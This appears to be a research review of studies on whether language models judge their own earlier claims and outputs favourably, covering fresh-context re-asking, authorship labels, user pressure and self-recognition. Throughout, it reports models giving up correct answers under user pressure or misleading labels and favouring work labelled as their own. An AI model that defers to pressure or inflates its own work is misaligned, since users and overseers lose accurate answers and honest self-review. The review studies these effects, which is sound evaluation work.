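On average, "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. The word gives no information about where the error is or how to fix it, so the models must already have been able to correct many of these errors. But it does signal that something may be wrong, and every item in the three tests contains an error, so the results don't show whether "Wait" would also lead models to abandon correct answers.

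The 64.5% figure is also a poor guide to how many of their own errors models could correct, because most of the planted errors are easy to fix. When Tsui put three small models' own errors in the user's message, the models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the test. He treats this as a lower bound on the errors they had the knowledge to catch. It may not be a strict lower bound, because he selected errors that the models had left uncorrected, and a second attempt would probably fix a few of those by chance. The models may have been unable to correct the errors that remained.

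These rates are far below the nearly 70% that Hu and colleagues found for small models. Hu's test was easier in one respect, because a larger model had already located the faulty fact and turned it into a question. In Tsui's test, the small models had to find the error in a whole solution and then finish the problem. Moving text to the user's turn may therefore help little if the model still has to find the error, which is another reason to re-ask about one claim at a time. *Cross-Context Review* (2026), which has models review whole outputs in a new session, proposes that the new session removes the trigger for the blind spot but doesn't test this.

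### Commitment and coherence

Khullar and colleagues suggest that writing something acts as a commitment, which biases the model's later judgment of it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues tested a similar idea in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025). They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city and then give a final answer. Before the final answer, they either showed the model its first answer or replaced it with "xx". Some prompts also included advice presented as coming from another model.

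The model changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the first answer was hidden, but in only 13.1% when it was visible. Without advice, it never changed a visible answer. The difference nearly disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another model, with rates of 33.2% when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. This is good evidence that the model was committed to its own answer, because seeing the same answer had little influence when it was attributed to another model.

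Kumaran and colleagues tested two other explanations. One is that the model copies whatever answer it sees. To test this, they asked it an easy question, which of two numbers was even, and replaced its first answer with the wrong one. The model changed 74.5% of these wrong answers, compared with 8.8% of its own, which were all correct. So it doesn't always copy the answer it sees, though it might still do so when it is unsure, as it often was about latitudes. The other explanation is that text in the prompt outweighs what the model learned in training, but the bias remained when the cities were fictitious and the prompt contained all the information needed to answer.

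Other studies fit the commitment explanation. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* reports, from experiments with 19 models, that models may favour their earlier choices when evaluating options. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, finds that a model's stated confidence reflects its readiness to commit to an answer more than the answer's accuracy. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that asking a question again in the same conversation corrected almost no wrong answers. Three confirmations of 1859 in the original conversation are therefore little more evidence than one.

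A model committed to its earlier answer can still overreact to disagreement. In the latitude experiment, advice that contradicted a hidden first answer shifted the model's confidence about 2.6 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. If a user says the date is wrong, this sensitivity may outweigh the model's commitment, so an objection can produce a different verdict than a neutral question would in the same conversation.

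Khullar and colleagues suggest that a language model may act as if committed to its earlier text because training makes models behave like coherent agents. An assistant that contradicts its previous turn may seem unreliable, so training could favour replies that fit what came before. If so, models should show less of this bias before such training. The study of overconfidence in six open models offers some indirect support. In that study, presenting answers as the user's narrowed the gap in calibration (how well confidence matches accuracy) between models with and without instruction tuning (training to follow requests). But this doesn't show that a pressure for coherence causes the bias, and Khullar and colleagues leave the mechanism to future work.

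### Too few examples of self-correction

Tsui's explanation is instead that models rarely see anyone correct themselves in their later training. He counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in the example answers developers use for this training. In five common datasets for models without extended reasoning, the median answer contained none. In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170.

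He then trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two datasets, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. The model improved on maths problems even though more than 98% of the examples weren't about maths, so it seems to have learned a general habit. The formula slightly overstates the improvement, because accuracy on errors in the user's message fell in two of the three tests. But accuracy on errors in the model's own output rose by much more, from 2% to 36% for school maths. Reasoning models, whose training includes many corrections, had small or even negative blind spots.

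This is strong evidence about errors that a model can correct as it writes, but it explains self-attribution bias less well. If a lack of corrections in the training data caused both problems, reasoning models should rate their own work fairly, and Khullar and colleagues found that they don't. Correcting an answer and scoring it may call for different habits. A model can learn to write "Wait" and revise a sum halfway through an answer, yet still score the finished answer too highly.

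Tsui also recorded activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) in two small models, for the same errors in the user's message and in the model's own output. He then shifted the activations for errors in the model's output towards those for errors in the user's message. With the strongest shift, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on school maths rose from 2% to 31%, while a random shift of the same size had almost no effect. Accuracy was still far below the 65% it reached when the error was in the user's message. The position of the error therefore affects whether the model corrects it, but the speaker and the turn always change together in Tsui's design, so he can't tell which of them matters.

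### Mistakes the model works around

Tsui did not ask for a check in either condition. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) asked the model to check the reasoning, using the same wording in every condition. They planted a wrong intermediate result in the part of the model's turn that holds its reasoning. In some conditions they also repeated the result word for word elsewhere, such as in a user message or a block labelled as memory. They then counted how often the model explicitly said the result was wrong.

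Llama 3.3 70B never caught the error on logic puzzles when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, but caught it 93% of the time when a user message repeated it. On maths problems, Qwen2.5 72B's rate rose from 17% to 43% when the error was repeated in a user message, and to 70% when it was repeated in a memory block. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, repeating the error in at least one of the new positions produced a statistically significant increase, though each combination had only 30 problems.

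Repetition alone doesn't seem to be the reason, because a second copy inside the model's own reasoning raised the rate by only 7 points. Setting the repeated claim apart helped. For Qwen2.5 72B on maths, simple brackets or tags around it raised the rate by 17 to 23 points, and the memory label added another 30. General warnings that earlier steps might contain errors didn't help.

The models often worked out the right answer anyway, without mentioning the wrong step, and repeating the claim elsewhere had no significant effect on their final answers. Chen and colleagues therefore conclude that the models could check the claim but didn't treat a line of their own reasoning as something they could single out and reject. On this account, a model may leave an error uncorrected even though it can detect it and isn't committed to it.

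This could distort a comparison between the original conversation and a fresh context. If the researcher asks the model to "check your answer" in the original conversation but shows it a single sentence in the fresh context, the model has an advantage in the fresh context because it is shown which claim to check. To avoid this, the researcher can quote the sentence about 1859 in both settings and ask whether it is correct. In the original conversation, however, quoting the sentence also puts a copy of the claim in the user's turn, which may itself make the model more likely to reject it.

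## Reviewing in a new session without the earlier conversation

Quoting the sentence about 1859 in both settings makes the two questions the same, but the fresh context still lacks the rest of the original conversation. That includes the user's instructions, which may have changed what counts as a good answer. For example, if a teacher had asked for false statements for a quiz, the model might approve "The Suez Canal opened in 1859" in that conversation only because it suits the quiz. The fresh context also lacks the model's earlier reasoning, any pressure from the user, and perhaps thousands of words of other text. Removing any of these could change a verdict even if the model had no bias towards its own work.

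### Length and conflicting statements

Long inputs can make models less accurate. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, inserted irrelevant text between a problem and the question about it. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, yet its accuracy was 24.2% lower than on the short versions. The drop may be smaller for stronger models. When the researchers inserted 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by only 1 point on the same kind of questions, though it fell by 7 on school maths. A model may therefore check a claim less accurately at the end of a long conversation simply because the input is long.

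When the task is to find a fact in the text, the content of the extra text seems to matter more than its length. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" among other text and asked for the code. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, was right at least 96% of the time even with 32,000 tokens of neutral filler. When Liu replaced the filler with statements in the same format, some of which gave the river a different code, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. This drop overstates the harm, because nothing in the text shows which code is right, so even a perfect reader would have to guess. A model that checks the Suez date can also draw on its training. Still, a conversation that repeats 1859 several times might do more harm than a much longer one about something else.

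Real conversations contain this kind of repetition. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, had GPT-5.2 continue 150 logged chats and used another model to look for material that GPT-5.2 had wrongly carried over from earlier replies. About 14% of the 729 responses contained such material, and 27 repeated a false fact. When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with filler of the same length and regenerated the flagged responses, all 96 cases in the three most common categories of error disappeared.

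Length alone therefore didn't produce these errors. But the test can't show much more, since a false fact can't carry over from a history that no longer contains it, and some of the errors would probably have disappeared on a second attempt anyway. The result can also be explained without any bias towards the model's own text, since the model may have repeated the false fact only because it was in the history.

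### Pressure from the user

A user who argues for a wrong answer can influence the model even after withdrawing it. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) tested seven open models on two benchmarks, using conversations in which a user argues for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, more insistently each time, and then withdraws it. A model counted as recovered on a benchmark only if its answers returned almost to what they were without pressure. This happened in 2 of the 14 model-benchmark pairs when the user admitted to being wrong, in 3 when the user asked the model to verify the answer, and in all 14 when Shnaidman deleted the history.

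The last result is close to guaranteed, because a prompt without its history is nearly the same as the prompt without pressure. The first two are more informative, because they suggest that a neutral request to check the answer may not undo earlier pressure while that pressure remains in the conversation. Conversation length doesn't explain the effect, since neutral conversations in place of the pressure had almost no effect.

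The conversations also contain the model's own replies, and Shnaidman can't separate their effect from that of the user's messages. The latitude experiment by Kumaran and colleagues comes closer to separating the two. When advice contradicted the model's first answer, the model switched in 85.0% of cases if the researchers hid that answer, but in only 39.2% if they left it visible. Seeing its earlier answer made the model less likely to switch, while the advice made it more likely to. If a user has objected to 1859 and the model has defended it, a fresh context removes both influences, so the verdict could move in either direction.

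How a disagreement is presented to a model also affects its answer. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) collected multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed and one of them was right. In one setting, a user challenged a model's answer with the other model's full reasoning. In the other, the model saw both answers side by side and was asked to choose the more accurate one. Eight models gave up a correct answer in an average of 45% of cases after a user's challenge, compared with 31% in the side-by-side setting. Only GPT-4o mini did so less often after a user's challenge.

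The side-by-side setting was only slightly more accurate overall, though, because the models also gave up wrong answers more often when a user challenged them (66% against 56%). If right and wrong first answers count equally, they ended up with the right answer in roughly 61% of cases after a challenge and 62% side by side. The main difference was how often they switched. When told "The answer should be C" without reasons, they gave up 76% of their correct answers.

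### Removing the history piece by piece

A researcher can delete parts of a conversation separately to see which ones affect the answer. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, first checked that a model answered a factual question correctly in two wordings. A simulated user then pushed a false answer until the model adopted it. From that point, the researchers asked the same final question after different versions of the history. Llama 3.2 3B gave these results in 46 such conversations:

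| History before the final question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the pressure and the adopted false answer | 16 of 46 |
| Only the original question and the model's correct first answer | 32 of 46 |
| Only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement | 42 of 46 |
| None (fresh context) | 41 of 46 |

A short neutral history did as well as no history, so having an earlier exchange doesn't seem to be the problem. The pressure and the adopted answer are more likely causes, but the neutral history removes both, so we can't tell which one matters.

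These samples are small. Only the difference between the full and the neutral history remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and the Qwen and DeepSeek models in the same experiment showed no significant difference. Results also varied between runs. In an earlier run with a slightly different setup, Llama was right in only 7 of the 46 conversations with the full history. Six larger models showed no benefit from a fresh context. Across 87 cases in which they had adopted a false answer, they were right 79 times with the history and 75 times without it.

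A fresh context can also remove good evidence. When a model reversed its answer during a conversation, Dutta and colleagues asked the question again in two fresh contexts, with a different wording in each, and returned an answer only if the two answers agreed. In 200 cases where the user's correction was right, the models gave the correct answer 163 times without this check and never with it, because the fresh contexts did not contain the correction.

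The same could happen with the Suez date if the user had pasted in an encyclopaedia entry that gives 1869. Unless the researcher also copies the entry into the fresh context, the model may seem to have simply given in to the user.

### The effect of visible reasoning

Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and a fresh context usually shows only the answer. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, measured what this does to verdicts. In one test, Qwen3-8B answered 500 factual questions and got 23.2% right. Other models, and Qwen3-8B itself, then judged each answer with and without the reasoning behind it. The table gives the share of answers that some of these judges approved:

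| Judge | Answer alone | Answer with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.4% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.8% | 35.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% | 18.8% |

The weaker judges were more likely to approve wrong answers when the answers came with fluent reasoning, while two of the stronger judges used the reasoning to find errors. Seeing the reasoning reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's wrongful approvals from 22.0% to 5.8% of all answers, but raised its wrongful rejections from 2.2% to 10.2%. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers, however, its reasoning made every judge more lenient, including the stronger ones.

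Removing the reasoning can therefore make a weak model stricter and a strong one more lenient. A strong model might accept the wrong date, 1859, in a fresh context because the step that introduced the error is no longer there.

Tu and colleagues also had three Qwen models judge their own answers immediately after writing them. Qwen3-8B approved 61.4% of its answers. Acting as an outside judge of the same answers, it approved 61.7% when shown the reasoning and 53.7% when not. Two larger Qwen models, judging the same answers and reasoning, approved 62.6% and 65.1%.

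The fall of nearly 8 points, from 61.4% to 53.7%, disappears when the outside judge sees the reasoning, so a researcher who compared only those two figures might wrongly blame self-attribution bias. Qwen3-14B shows the same pattern. Qwen3-32B, however, approved fewer answers right after writing them (79.5%) than as an outside judge, whether it saw the reasoning (83.9%) or not (85.1%). None of the three models therefore favoured its answers by much just because it had written them a moment earlier. But all three come from one family and had to judge without reasoning first, so larger models that think before judging may behave differently.

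Researchers can add a second fresh context that includes the original reasoning. If the verdict changes only when the reasoning is missing, the change is due to what the judge could read. However, the reasoning, like any long text, could reveal its author.

### Whether a new session finds more errors

Developers often want to know whether a model reviews its work better in a new session. Song Tae-Eun tested this in *Cross-Context Review*, first published in March 2026 and later revised. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 texts in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts. Song had five errors planted in each text, 150 in total. The same model then reviewed every text three times under each of four conditions.

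Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of reported problems that match a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that the review reports. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a review reports eight problems in a text with five planted errors, and two of them match. Precision is 25%, recall is 40%, and F1 is about 31%. A review can't get a high F1 by reporting everything that looks suspicious, because its precision would fall. The results below are averages over all reviews:

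| Condition | What the reviewer sees | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New session | The text alone | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | The full conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New session with the request | The text and the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | The full conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

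The first version of the study reported that the new session beat all three alternatives. For the revision, Song excluded one of the three runs of the single same-session review. In that run, 92% of the descriptions of problems also appeared word for word in the script that had written the results file, so Song couldn't confirm that they came from the model's reviews. The excluded run had a low score, and without it only the advantage over a second review in the same session is statistically significant (p = 0.004). The advantage over a single same-session review could easily be chance (p = 0.26). The comparison with the new session that included the request is closer to significance (p = 0.057), but it provides no evidence that knowing the original instructions helped.

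Even the remaining result is uncertain. The new session scored 37.2% in the first run but only 25.0% and 23.7% in the next two, and in the third run it was level with the repeated review. The model also reviewed in Korean in the original session but in English in the new ones, and the scoring compared its descriptions with a list of errors written in Korean. Using English may have helped the model reason but also lowered its score.

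The experiment is also a weak test of self-preference. The errors were planted, so the model had not made them itself, and Khullar and colleagues found that models were most lenient when they had actually written the text in their own turn. A second review in the same session is also written with the first review in context. If the second review mostly adds further complaints, as its low precision suggests, it could score worse without any favouritism.

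### Accepting corrections to one's own draft

Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, used drafts that models had written under simple instructions, such as writing everything in capital letters or including a certain word. A program checked the drafts, and for each one that broke an instruction, the researchers found one small edit that fixed the problem without breaking another instruction. They then asked two models whether to accept the edit. One had written the draft and still had the whole conversation in its context. The other came from a different model family and was given the task, the draft and the edit in a fresh context. Neither was told that the program had approved the edit.

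If authors defend their work, they should reject good edits more often than the fresh judges do. Over 85 drafts, authors rejected 15.3% and fresh judges 20.4%. The difference is −5.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −12.9 to +2.7, so the study found no sign that authors resist corrections. The results for the four authors vary widely:

| Author of the draft | Drafts | Rejected by the author | Rejected by the fresh judge |
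|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 34 | 13.7% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 19 | 17.5% | 15.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19 | 15.8% | 29.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13 | 15.4% | 43.6% |

The author models all rejected close to 15% of the edits, so most of the variation comes from the fresh judges. This is the main reason the result need not contradict the leniency Khullar and colleagues found. They showed the same patch to the same model in two places, whereas Guey and Bougault changed the model along with the context. Llama 3.3 70B rejected far fewer edits than its fresh judges, but those judges may have been unusually strict. If Llama would have rejected only 5% of the edits in a fresh context, its 15.4% as an author would be a sign of defensiveness that this design would not detect.

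Statistical precision is another limit. Guey and Bougault say they can't exclude effects smaller than about 13 points. Their interval seems to rule out authors being more than 2.7 points more reluctant than the fresh judges, but only for the judges they used, because more lenient judges would have shifted the whole interval upwards.

The task also leaves little room for favouritism, because it is easy to see whether a text is all in capitals once someone proposes the change. The quality of a patch or an essay can be judged more generously. The researchers chose mid-tier models because the strongest ones make few mistakes on such instructions, so the result may not apply to the strongest models.

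Accepting an edit also differs from rating a draft, because a model could overrate its draft and still accept an improvement to it. In the conversation where the model wrote the draft, the edit arrives as a suggestion from the user, and Kim and Khashabi found that most models give way more readily in that position. This might offset some reluctance to change their own text. A cleaner test would give the model the same edit in both the original conversation and a new session, and would include harmful edits to see whether it accepts those just as easily.

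## Telling the judge who wrote the text

When a model is re-asked about its own claim in a fresh context, the prompt leaves out who made the claim, because that information alone can change the verdict. If a researcher opens a new conversation and writes, "You said earlier that the Suez Canal opened in 1859. Is that correct?", the prompt attributes the claim to the model again, and the model might endorse it for that reason.

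A label saying who wrote a claim can be real evidence. A model that is usually right about dates has some reason to trust a date it gave before, so a label that shifts its verdict doesn't always reveal a bias. But the label still spoils the test, because the test is meant to measure how the model judges the claim itself, and the label mixes in how much the model trusts the source.

To measure the effect of an authorship label, researchers have to keep the text fixed and change only the label. A judge might still recognise its own style when the label names someone else, which can interfere with the measurement. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* by giving the judges no prose to recognise.

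### Labels on selections that have no style

In one experiment, ten models chose from a pool of 200 pre-written sentences, each describing an event, a character, a setting or a style for a story. Each model picked the 20 sentences it considered most useful for a single story, and did this 30 times. The 300 selections contain none of the models' own wording, but they reflect different tastes. A simple classifier that compared each selection with the most similar ones identified the right model 50.7% of the time, where guessing would give 10%.

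The same ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four criteria, such as originality and coherence. In the blind experiment, the prompt didn't mention who had made the selection. Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score, with Kimi K2.6 showing the largest gap, at 1.09 points. But nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best, so its high scores may have been deserved. To allow for this, the researchers fitted the following model:

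score = baseline + S × own + judge's leniency + selecting model's quality + effect of the particular selection

Here "own" is 1 if the judge made the selection and 0 otherwise, so S is the self-preference that remains. With all ten judges, S was +0.181. Two of them, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, hardly distinguished between selections, giving one of two adjacent scores in at least 81% of their ratings on each criterion. Without these two, S fell to +0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to +0.06.

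A judge that gives everything a similar score can seem to favour itself. If the other judges rate its selections poorly, its usual 5 or 6 looks generous, even though it would give anyone's selections a similar score. This is a good reason to leave such judges out.

The average was nearly zero, but individual judges differed widely. Before any adjustment, GPT-5.5 scored its own selections 0.86 points higher than the others, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored its own 0.90 points lower. The blind experiment is therefore good evidence against a self-preference shared by all judges, but individual judges may still have one.

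For the labelled experiment, Chae and colleagues built 40 pairs for each judge. Each pair had one of the judge's own selections and one by another model that the judge had scored almost equally when blind. The judge then rated one selection at a time, and the prompt described it either as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model". Each description was true in half of the cases. The average scores were:

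| Who made the selection | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the score by about 0.43 points, while the real author made no measurable difference. All ten judges scored text higher when it was labeled as their own than when it was labeled as someone else's.

Compared with blind scoring, the self-label raised scores by about 0.15 points on average across the ten judges, and the other label lowered them by about 0.28. Some judges responded mainly to one label: Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores under the self-label, and GPT-5.5 lowered its scores under the other label. Comparing labelled scores with blind ones isolates the effect of the label less well than comparing the two labels with each other, because the labelled prompt also described the selection as the most useful one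 for writing a story.

The phrase "another AI wrote this" probably biases the model's answer. A researcher might add it to a fresh context to make the model more critical, and then find that the model endorses fewer true claims as well as fewer false ones.

The researchers repeated the labelled experiment with 90 research proposals, after a model that wasn't among the judges had rewritten them all in a uniform style. The self-label raised the overall score by 0.196 points on a scale from 1 to 10. It also raised the novelty score but lowered the feasibility score by 0.116, so the label doesn't simply make judges more generous. Neither stories nor proposals have a correct answer, so these experiments don't show how a label affects a judgment about a fact.

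### Labels on an argument for a wrong answer

In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tested models on factual questions. They told seven models to argue for the wrong options in 2,052 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 school and professional subjects. In a new session, the same model answered the question normally. If it was right, the researchers showed it one of the arguments and asked again.

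In one version, the prompt said only that the reasoning supported another choice. In the other, it added that the model had produced this reasoning in an earlier session when asked the same question. The table shows how often the models abandoned their correct answers:

| Model | No author given | Labelled as the model's own | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3% | 83.0% | +18.7 |
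| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3% | 54.3% | +15.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% | +7.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.8% | 80.4% | +4.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5% | 20.3% | +2.9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 23.0% | 24.0% | +0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.3% | 97.8% | +0.5 |
| Average | 48.7% | 55.7% | +7.1 |

The label increased the rate for every model, although Llama 3.1 8B already gave way so often that its rate had little room to rise. All seven models ran with reasoning turned off, so the effect may differ in models that reason before they answer.

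A self-label can therefore make a model give up a right answer as well as defend a wrong one. In the latitude experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, the model stuck to its first answer when it saw that answer as its own, but not when the prompt attributed it to another model. Here the label instead supports the challenge to the model's answer. A model that would give 1869 as the opening date might switch to 1859 if the prompt said it had argued for 1859 before. Endorsing 1859 would then not show that the model lacked the right date or was unwilling to admit an error.

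The label in this experiment is true but misleading because it omits that the researchers instructed the model to argue for that option. The model could reasonably treat the argument as its own honest view from earlier. Nikeghbal and colleagues also did not test a prompt that attributed the argument to another model, so perhaps any remark about where an argument came from makes it more persuasive.

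Debates between models give some support to this simpler explanation. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, had copies of the same model answer a question, look at one another's answers and then answer again. Each copy saw its own previous answer and that of one peer, with or without labels saying which was which. For cases where the two answers differed, they calculated

identity bias = (P − O with labels) − (P − O without labels)

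where P is the share of cases in which the model adopts the peer's answer and O is the share in which it keeps its own. Because the debaters are copies of one model, P and O should be about equal on average when there are no labels.

With labels, Qwen2.5-32B adopted the peer's answer to medical questions 80.0% of the time and kept its own 19.2% of the time. Without labels, the figures were 51.2% and 48.8%, so its identity bias was 0.584. The labels shifted models towards the peer's answer in 18 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and towards their own in the other two.

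A self-label thus reduced the weight of the model's own answer in most of these debates, but increased the weight of its own argument in *Who Flips?* In both studies, labels usually helped whichever answer challenged the model's current one. Removing the labels did more good than harm for Qwen2.5-32B on the medical questions. The model gave up right answers for a peer's wrong ones 64.3% less often, while its rate of switching from wrong answers to right ones fell by only 14.9%.

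### "You wrote this" and a model's name

Some experiments label texts with the names of real models, which mixes two possible effects. When Claude is the judge, the label "Claude wrote this" may lead it to identify the text as its own, but may also bring in what it learned about Claude's reputation in training.

Reputation seems to matter in an experiment reported in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025). ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each wrote a blog post for each of ten titles, then chose the best post for each title and rated them all. Without labels, Gemini chose its own posts 45.3% of the time. This fell to 11.3% when the posts carried Gemini's name and rose to 51.4% when they carried Claude's, which a general preference for one's own name can't explain.

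Claude's votes for its own posts rose from 46.7% without labels to 60% with true ones. This could be self-preference, but the label "Claude" also raised scores from the other judges, so Claude may have been responding to the same reputation as they were. With only 30 posts, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the reversals are large.

*Structured but Fragile* (Malacaria and Zhang, 2026), a cybersecurity study, found no overall effect on a judge's score when a security plan carried the judge's own name. Four models wrote the plans by choosing security measures for seven attack scenarios under different budgets. The same four model families then judged the plans on a six-level scale from very bad to excellent. The researchers first hid the names and then rotated them, labelling ChatGPT's plan as Claude's, Claude's as Gemini's, Gemini's as Grok's and Grok's as ChatGPT's.

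The average change over 108 comparisons was 0.0, partly because opposite shifts among the judges cancelled out: +0.33 for ChatGPT, +0.11 for Claude, −0.26 for Gemini and −0.19 for Grok. The study gives no confidence intervals, so it is unclear whether these individual shifts are more than chance. The judges also saw the four named plans together, so a change in how they rated one name could affect their scores for the others.

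Another possibility is that the judges didn't connect the names with themselves. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked models to match positive and negative words with one of two model names. On ChatGPT's website, GPT-4o favoured GPT over Claude in 90% of its matches. Through the developer interface, where no hidden instruction told it which model it was, it did so in 51%.

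This result changed when a sentence was added to the prompt telling GPT-4o which model it was. GPT-4o favoured GPT in 91% of its matches when told that it was ChatGPT, but in only 0.4% when told that it was Claude. A model's name may therefore work as a self-label only if the model knows that the name is its own. The prompt outline that Malacaria and Zhang publish introduces the judge as a cybersecurity expert and doesn't say which model it is. Their judges are newer than GPT-4o and may know their names anyway, but the study doesn't report checking whether they do.

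Labels did affect the judges' scores. When the researchers called a deliberately poor plan the "optimal defender", its average score rose from 1.76 to 3.44. It scored higher than the truly optimal plan in 26% of cases, and in 71% of cases in a version with numerical scores and no instruction to judge plans by how much they reduced risk. It is less surprising that "optimal" changed the scores more than a name did, because the word describes quality.

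### How large the effects are

These studies use different scales, so it helps to express each change as a share of the distance from the lowest possible score to the highest. The table includes the test in which Khullar and colleagues stated in words who had written an insecure patch:

| Study and label | Change in score | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues, story selections: own or another model's | 0.43 on a scale of 1 to 7 | 7% |
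| Chae and colleagues, research proposals: own or another model's | 0.196 on a scale of 1 to 10 | 2% |
| Khullar and colleagues, insecure patches: own, another model's or no author | Typically within 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 10 | Up to 5% |
| Malacaria and Zhang, security plans: judge's own name or no name | 0.0 on average, from −0.26 to +0.33 by judge | 0% on average, from −5% to +7% |
| Saraf and colleagues, blog posts: names of real models | Up to 12 points out of 100 | Up to 12% |
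| Malacaria and Zhang, poor security plan: "optimal" or no name | 1.68 on a scale of 1 to 6 | 34% |

On this measure, the results for authorship labels disagree less than they seem to. The effect Chae and colleagues found for stories is only slightly larger than the differences Khullar and colleagues considered small. The 12% for blog posts is higher partly because it is the largest change in that study rather than an average.

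Expressing an effect as a share of the whole scale can make it look smaller than it is, because judges don't spread their scores evenly over the scale. In the story experiment, the label changed scores on the most affected criterion by 0.57 points, about a third of the scores' standard deviation.

Small changes in score can also decide a close choice. In the blog experiment, labels moved quality ratings by at most 12 points but moved votes for the best post by up to 50. A yes/no question about a claim forces a similar choice, so telling the model "you wrote this" would probably matter most for claims on which it is nearly undecided, and very little for a date it knows well.

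## Whether models recognise their own unlabelled text

When a fresh context leaves out the label "you wrote this", the test is blind only if the model can't tell from the text that it is the author. It might, for example, recognise "The Suez Canal opened in 1859" as its own sentence. Studies of self-recognition disagree about how likely this is, partly because they use different tasks.

### Three tasks and what guessing scores

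In the pairwise task, the judge picks its own text out of two, so guessing scores 50%. In the naming task, the judge picks the author from a list, and guessing scores 10% if the list has ten candidates.

The yes/no task shows one text and asks "Did you write this?" It is the closest to fresh-context re-asking, but the hardest to score. If one text in ten is the judge's own, a judge that always answers "no" is right 90% of the time without recognising anything. Balanced accuracy corrects for this:

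balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of own texts claimed + share of other texts disowned)

A judge that always gives the same answer scores 50%, whatever the mix of texts.

### Recognition and preference rise together

The debate largely starts with Panickssery and colleagues, who had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarise news articles from XSUM in one sentence each and from CNN/DailyMail in three or four short lines. Each model then saw pairs of summaries and had to pick its own. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time when the other summary came from one of the other two models or a human writer. The two weaker models scored close to chance. On XSUM, Llama 2 reversed its choice in 83% of cases when the two summaries swapped places.

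The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, and measured whether they also came to prefer them. As a control, they trained other copies on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary. These are the results for GPT-3.5 on CNN/DailyMail, where each score is the average probability it gave to its own summary:

| Training | "Which did you write?" | "Which do you prefer?" |
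|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Recognise its own CNN/DailyMail summaries | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Recognise its own XSUM summaries | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Pick the more readable summary | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Pick the longer summary | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Pick the summary with more vowels | 0.18 | 0.17 |

Self-recognition and self-preference are correlated, which Panickssery and colleagues treat as initial evidence that recognition causes preference. They also checked whether training had improved the models' summaries, which would justify the preference, but judges slightly preferred the summaries from before training.

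The control tasks allow another explanation, however. Training GPT-3.5 to pick the longer summary taught it nothing about authorship, yet its recognition and self-preference scores fell to almost the same level. Both questions show two summaries and ask for a "1" or a "2", so the model may have learned one rule for choosing and applied it to both. The scores would then move together even if recognition had no effect on preference. The Llama 2 results add little, because the paper reports over 90% accuracy after training but its table gives recognition scores of only 0.45 and 0.59 on the collections the model was trained on.

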